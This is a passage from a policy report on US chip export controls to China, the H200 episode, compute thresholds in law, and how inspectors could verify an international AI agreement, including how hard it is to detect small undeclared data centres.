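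G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is developing a system of this kind that covers how chips are used but not whether models are safe. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as a way to make the use of computing more transparent across Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain. Companies in the Gulf want continued access to American chips, so they have a reason to offer information that a supplier could not otherwise obtain. Chinese companies have less reason to do so if they expect the United States to refuse them the best chips whatever they disclose.

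### Testing the models themselves

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can help with something harmful, such as attacking a computer network or making a pathogen. Testers need access to the model, and often to a version without the safeguards that make it refuse such requests. They also need experts who can judge whether its answers would work. Chip suppliers have no special advantage in obtaining this access or expertise.

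Knowing that a model behaves safely is harder still. A test covers only a sample of situations, and users may connect the model to new tools or ask it to do things no tester imagined. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for problems and withdraw it, but once the developer publishes the weights, others can change the model's behaviour and run it without telling the developer.

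Governments mostly rely on law and voluntary agreements to enforce these conditions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. This threshold is used to decide which models need examining and doesn't measure whether they are safe. The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to companies that offer such models in the EU, regardless of who supplied their chips.

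A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that needed 10^25 operations can be matched two years later with about 3 × 10^23, far below the threshold. But developers keep enlarging their training runs, so the same threshold catches more models that are no longer at the frontier. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. That would spare smaller developers some work but would not cover capable models trained with less compute.

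A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on large training runs and on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is administratively possible, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to mislead the government. The EU has the same weakness, because it relies on developers' own compute figures and has no independent technical means of checking them.

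Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Voluntary access avoids the need to choose a compute threshold and lets testers examine what a model can do, but a developer can decline to take part. Several leading companies have also published policies on when they will strengthen safeguards or hold back a model. These policies cover conditions that no chip supplier could check, but they depend on each company's willingness to keep them when a competitor is about to release something better.

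These arrangements mostly don't cover a Chinese developer that trains a model in China and publishes its weights. The EU could act if the company offered the model in Europe, and British testers could examine the published weights, but only after release. Before then, no government but China's could compel the company to have the model tested.

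## Can a country withhold chips and still bargain over their use?

A foreign government that wants Chinese developers to submit their models for testing has to bargain with Beijing. Chips are the most obvious thing the United States has to offer, and Americans disagree about whether selling them would help. Supporters of sales think a country that relies on American chips will accept conditions to keep getting them. Opponents reply that China will rely on them only until it can make enough of its own, and that it will still have the chips it bought.

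### What a supplier can threaten

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become addicted to American technology. Nvidia has made a milder case for sales. Butler's *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* quotes a company spokesperson who said that American industry should compete for "vetted and approved commercial business" and that critics of the sales were unintentionally helping foreign competitors.

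Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, develop the argument most fully, though their aim is to prevent a war over Taiwan, not to make AI safe. If China seized TSMC's factories, it could not keep them running without Dutch machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. The risk of losing these supplies deters an invasion, but only while China still needs them. Pham and Scholten think each new export restriction weakens that deterrent, because a country that has already lost a supply has less to lose by going to war and more reason to build a replacement. They want narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them.

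Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that dependence on trade keeps the peace only if leaders expect the trade to continue. Expectations matter in the same way when bargaining over AI. A restriction with stated terms for its removal is an offer, but the American chip rules set conditions for buyers and don't specify what the Chinese government could do to get more chips. Pham and Scholten concede that anyone who expects a war soon might reasonably prefer a technological lead now to a deterrent that lasts.

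As opponents point out, a buyer keeps the chips it already has, so a threat to stop selling puts only future deliveries at risk. If chips last five years and a country buys the same number every year, it would still have four-fifths of its chips a year after the supplier stopped. But Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year. For a country whose purchases grow that fast, next year's deliveries would make up about 60 per cent of the computing power it owned at the end of that year, so losing them would hurt much more.

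That leverage shrinks as the buyer finds other suppliers. If its own factories could replace half of the missing chips, the loss would fall from 60 to 30 per cent. Selling chips to a fast-growing industry therefore gives the seller some influence for as long as the industry can't get them elsewhere. The H200 provides some evidence on whether a government would let its industry become that dependent.

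### How China received the H200

Beijing had already reacted badly to a weaker chip, the H20. After Washington lifted its ban on the chip in July 2025, the Chinese government reportedly ordered its technology companies to boycott Nvidia's chips, according to Butler. The Financial Times reported that senior officials found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting and that it helped turn regulators against the H20.

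By late December 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips for 2026, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures that Butler cites. Pham and Scholten note that the American government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing moved more slowly, and in July 2026 it was preparing to allow limited purchases. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports analysts' view that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 chips each, a tenth of what Washington had cleared each of them to buy, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Chinese regulators kept the rest out of the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers.

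| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026, as of December 2025 | More than 2 million |
| Nvidia's stock at the time | 700,000 |
| American clearance for each large buyer | Up to 100,000 |
| Held in Hong Kong by early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Entered mainland China by November 2026 | About 40,000 |

The last two figures come from Reuters and Grunewald's estimate, both described earlier, and the Hong Kong total may be too high. If it is right, most of the chips there are idle. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says Hong Kong cannot power them. At about one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, 600,000 chips would need 600 megawatts.

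In August Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China. It left them out again in November, when it stopped shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia may have had its own reasons for caution, since Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before and its board had just taken direct charge of export compliance.

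Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, instead said that the Chinese had placed few orders because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But Chinese companies had placed two million orders a year earlier, so they more likely stopped because their government would not let them install the chips than because they had lost interest.

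Tencent and ByteDance were willing to depend on Nvidia, but Beijing would not allow it. American influence over Chinese companies is of limited use in bargaining with Beijing if Beijing is prepared to make them go without the chips. Washington had also banned Nvidia's H20 chip and then permitted it within about three months, so Beijing had good reason to treat the supply as temporary if it expected another reversal.

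The evidence also gives some support to opponents of sales. Beijing let in just enough chips to relieve a shortage while its own factories grew, as a government would if it planned to stop buying foreign chips. Any H200s in Hong Kong are a reserve that Beijing could bring across the border when it wanted, even if Washington refused all further sales.

The H200 offer, however, only partly tested whether a country can bargain with chips. Washington asked buyers for promises about military use and customer screening, and asked for a quarter of the revenue, but it did not ask the Chinese government for any commitment on AI safety. It also did not offer the faster Blackwell chips, which Beijing might have found harder to turn down. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

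### Cutting off and looking in

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, distinguishes two kinds of supplier power that much of the argument about influence treats as one. Many international networks run through a few central hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from what passes through. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell.

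SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks about international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records and used them to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, under European law and the threat of American sanctions. A disconnected bank sends no messages through SWIFT, so excluding a bank also ends the Treasury's ability to monitor it there.

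Selling chips gives a supplier much more power to exclude rivals than to observe what they do. Renting chips out is closer to SWIFT, which allows both. The Carnegie Endowment's case for leaving cloud access open is essentially a case for observation, while the remote-access rule of November 2026 mostly gives up observation in exchange for exclusion.

Farrell and Newman also argued that a state that controls a hub needs laws and agencies that can use that control. The United States lacked these for rented chips, since no rule required cloud companies to report what their Chinese customers used. Farrell and Newman expected targeted states to look for ways around the hubs. China's efforts to replace foreign chips fit that expectation, though they began before the present controls.

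### Trading access for safety

Some writers have proposed offering chips in return for commitments about how countries develop AI. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, set out one such plan in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name recalls Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953. Under that programme, the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons.

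Countries that joined O'Keefe's scheme would regulate their own most advanced AI to protect public safety. They would share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop outsiders from undercutting the scheme, for example by refusing them AI chips and cloud computing. O'Keefe expected the United States and its allies to start the scheme, since they control most of the supply of chips. Ansari describes a related proposal by Haydn Belfield that includes an agreement on secure chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

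Opponents of sales can also cite the nuclear precedent. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor after India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept running the reactor until 2010. Exporting countries responded to the breach by forming a suppliers' group that restricted exports further. However, most countries that accepted nuclear help on these terms kept their promises, and many of the agreements let inspectors check.

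O'Keefe's plan is easier to apply to a country that wants American chips and has no prospect of making its own, such as a Gulf state or Malaysia. China would begin outside the group, and its response to the H200 suggests that access to chips of that level would not tempt it to join. China would also have to believe that its access would last. Congress is considering bills that would tighten controls on chip sales and let it review individual licences, so a president who promised chips in return for safety measures might be unable to deliver them.

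Even a buyer willing to accept limits on how it uses chips would have to let someone check that it keeps to them. A seller can confirm that a country has passed a law on dangerous AI, but it needs inspectors, records or access to models to learn whether the country's laboratories obey that law. The United States and China would need the same kind of evidence about each other if each promised to limit its own AI development.

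### Three tasks for a two-sided agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. They start from the principle that governments must monitor every place with enough computing power to break the agreement. That requires an agreed compute threshold and gives inspectors three tasks.

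One task is to keep monitored chips from being used to break the rules. Governments would move all AI chips into registered buildings, where inspectors would at first have continuing access. Tamper-proof cameras would watch the machines, and instruments outside the chips would measure their power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a job that a laboratory had declared to see whether it gave the same result. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and prove that they stayed off. As a last resort, inspectors could have the whole building's power cut.

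Koopmanschap and Barten think this arrangement would be technically sufficient, largely because complete shutdown is always an option. Lowering the threshold would cost more but wouldn't make monitoring much harder in principle, because inspectors would monitor each chip individually. The arrangement relies on people and cameras at first because the chip mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least developed, as Ansari found.

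The second task is to keep new chips from escaping monitoring. Governments would track each chip from the factory to its registered building and normally refuse to transfer any to countries outside the agreement. But Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the concentrated supply chain around TSMC and ASML, and a separate Chinese one is now growing. Inspectors would know where to find SMIC's factories, but only Beijing could let them in.

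The remaining task is to find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement is most likely to fail at this task. Governments would in principle need to do it only once, when the agreement began, because successful tracking would stop new chips from reaching hidden sites, but they could hardly be sure they had found all the undeclared chips. Of the eight proposals, those that discuss detection rely mostly on satellites, electricity records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the literature covers this task less than the monitoring of known sites.

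The political obstacles could be larger than the technical ones. Koopmanschap and Barten did not work out how the United States and China would check each other's inspections, or say what should happen when someone discovers a breach. The United States has about eight times as many H100-equivalents as China, so it would have far more equipment under inspection. Rivals have accepted intrusive inspection before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Utah until 2001, and American inspectors lived beside one at Votkinsk in Russia. But those inspectors were counting missiles as they left the factory and did not need to know how the machines inside were used.

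### How small a site can hide

Satellites can reliably spot a 10-megawatt site, which holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of its cooling. The site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers rarely found on a building that small. A site a tenth of that size has air-cooled chillers that look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents and their cooling fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

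Electricity records are a poor way to find small AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, probably an undercount because it misses many in China. The same researchers estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, about what a hundred H100s need. Factories, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power all day, so an inspector would have to sort through a very large number of unrelated customers.

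The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it depends mainly on a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed the four smaller ones. Those misses show that small sites are hard to see, but four are too few to establish the size below which detection becomes unreliable. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have better detection methods than those in published research.

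The figure also assumes that nobody is hiding chips. If a state were, Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents couldn't be ruled out. Concealing 100,000 would be difficult because it would mean disguising about 100 megawatts of power use. They estimate that about a million chips worldwide have no traceable owner, which gives a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site.

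The limits in an agreement determine what a hidden site could do. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one of the strictest proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and later-stage training above 10^23. It would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations and any group of chips faster than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary AI servers.

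The 16-chip threshold makes sense given the ban. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need five years to do 10^24 operations, so a site too small to monitor could hardly break the ban on its own. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could do that many operations in a month, and one with 10,000 could do them in three days.

Other proposals set higher limits. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 operations, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, would allow runs of up to 10^27. The table shows how many H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach each limit in a year.

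| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 80 | 0.08 megawatts |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 operations | 80,000 | 80 megawatts |

Only the last of these sites is large enough for satellites to find reliably. Miotti and colleagues would also ban any cluster faster than 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection begins to fail. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, a tenth of a 10^27 limit. An agreement that satellites could police would therefore have allowed most of those models, while enforcing one strict enough to stop them would require finding sites that look like the back of a supermarket.

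The limit also has to fall as training methods improve. At the sixfold yearly rate given earlier, a limit that started at 10^27 would have to drop to 10^24 in a little under four years. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research partly for this reason. Koopmanschap and Barten mention research bans as a possible way to slow the fall but do not examine how well they would work.

### Why conditions need denial outside the agreement

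An agreement about how people use chips depends on keeping chips from people who have not accepted it. If a laboratory could buy the same processors without being inspected, it would have little reason to agree to inspection, and laboratories that had agreed would soon complain that their competitors had not. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme includes a presumption against transfers to outsiders, and why O'Keefe's includes export controls.

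Leaks would also undo the search for hidden chips, since smugglers could restock a country within a year of a thorough inspection. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 40,000 H100-equivalents a month into China in 2025. One month's supply, if assembled in one place, could do 10^24 operations in under a day.

Withholding chips is also the most readily available penalty for breaking an agreement on their use. It wouldn't work against China if China made enough of its own, and it wouldn't give China a way to punish the United States. China's nearest equivalent is its export controls on rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and electronic parts. Pham and Scholten describe how China has already used these controls in its disputes with Washington.

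Several proposals nonetheless contain few provisions on countries that have not joined. Only three of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include export controls on AI chips, and only the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would restrict non-members' cloud access. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, which is of limited use if unregistered chips are on sale in other countries.

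If China joined an agreement on how chips are used, it would have to withhold computing power from others too. Huawei could not sell Ascend chips to countries outside the agreement, and Chinese cloud companies could not rent computing power to laboratories there. China would also have to declare the chips it already has, including several hundred thousand that reached it illegally. Their serial numbers would help American prosecutors trace the sellers, so China would probably not declare them honestly unless the United States promised not to use them that way. Congress might dislike such a promise.

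The United States is withholding its best chips from China, the country whose signature an agreement on their use would most need. The controls could help prepare for an agreement if Washington offered to relax them once China accepted inspections. Without such an offer, they mainly encourage China to build chip factories that any later agreement would have to cover, and they give Beijing no reason to think that accepting inspections would bring it better chips.

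### The talks so far

The United States and China have discussed AI for several years without making chips part of the negotiations. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026.

Trump travelled to Beijing in May. The US and Chinese governments signed nothing on AI safeguards, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Pham and Scholten write that the summit produced no concrete framework for tariffs or export controls.

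Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a little more. The governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but AsiaOne's account of the next summit doesn't mention a meeting.

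That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access came into force. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI. In the same interview he said AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", which is a narrower promise. Either version would be very hard to check. A missile battery with a human operator and one without look the same in satellite images, and counting a country's chips does not show who approves its strikes.

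Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The two governments are therefore treating military safeguards separately from chips, which made the Shenzhen agreement easier to reach. It also means that neither side has yet offered a change in chip policy in return for a safety commitment, or the reverse.

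Chips remained in dispute after the meeting. The consultant George Chen thought the governments might begin with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to discuss tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.
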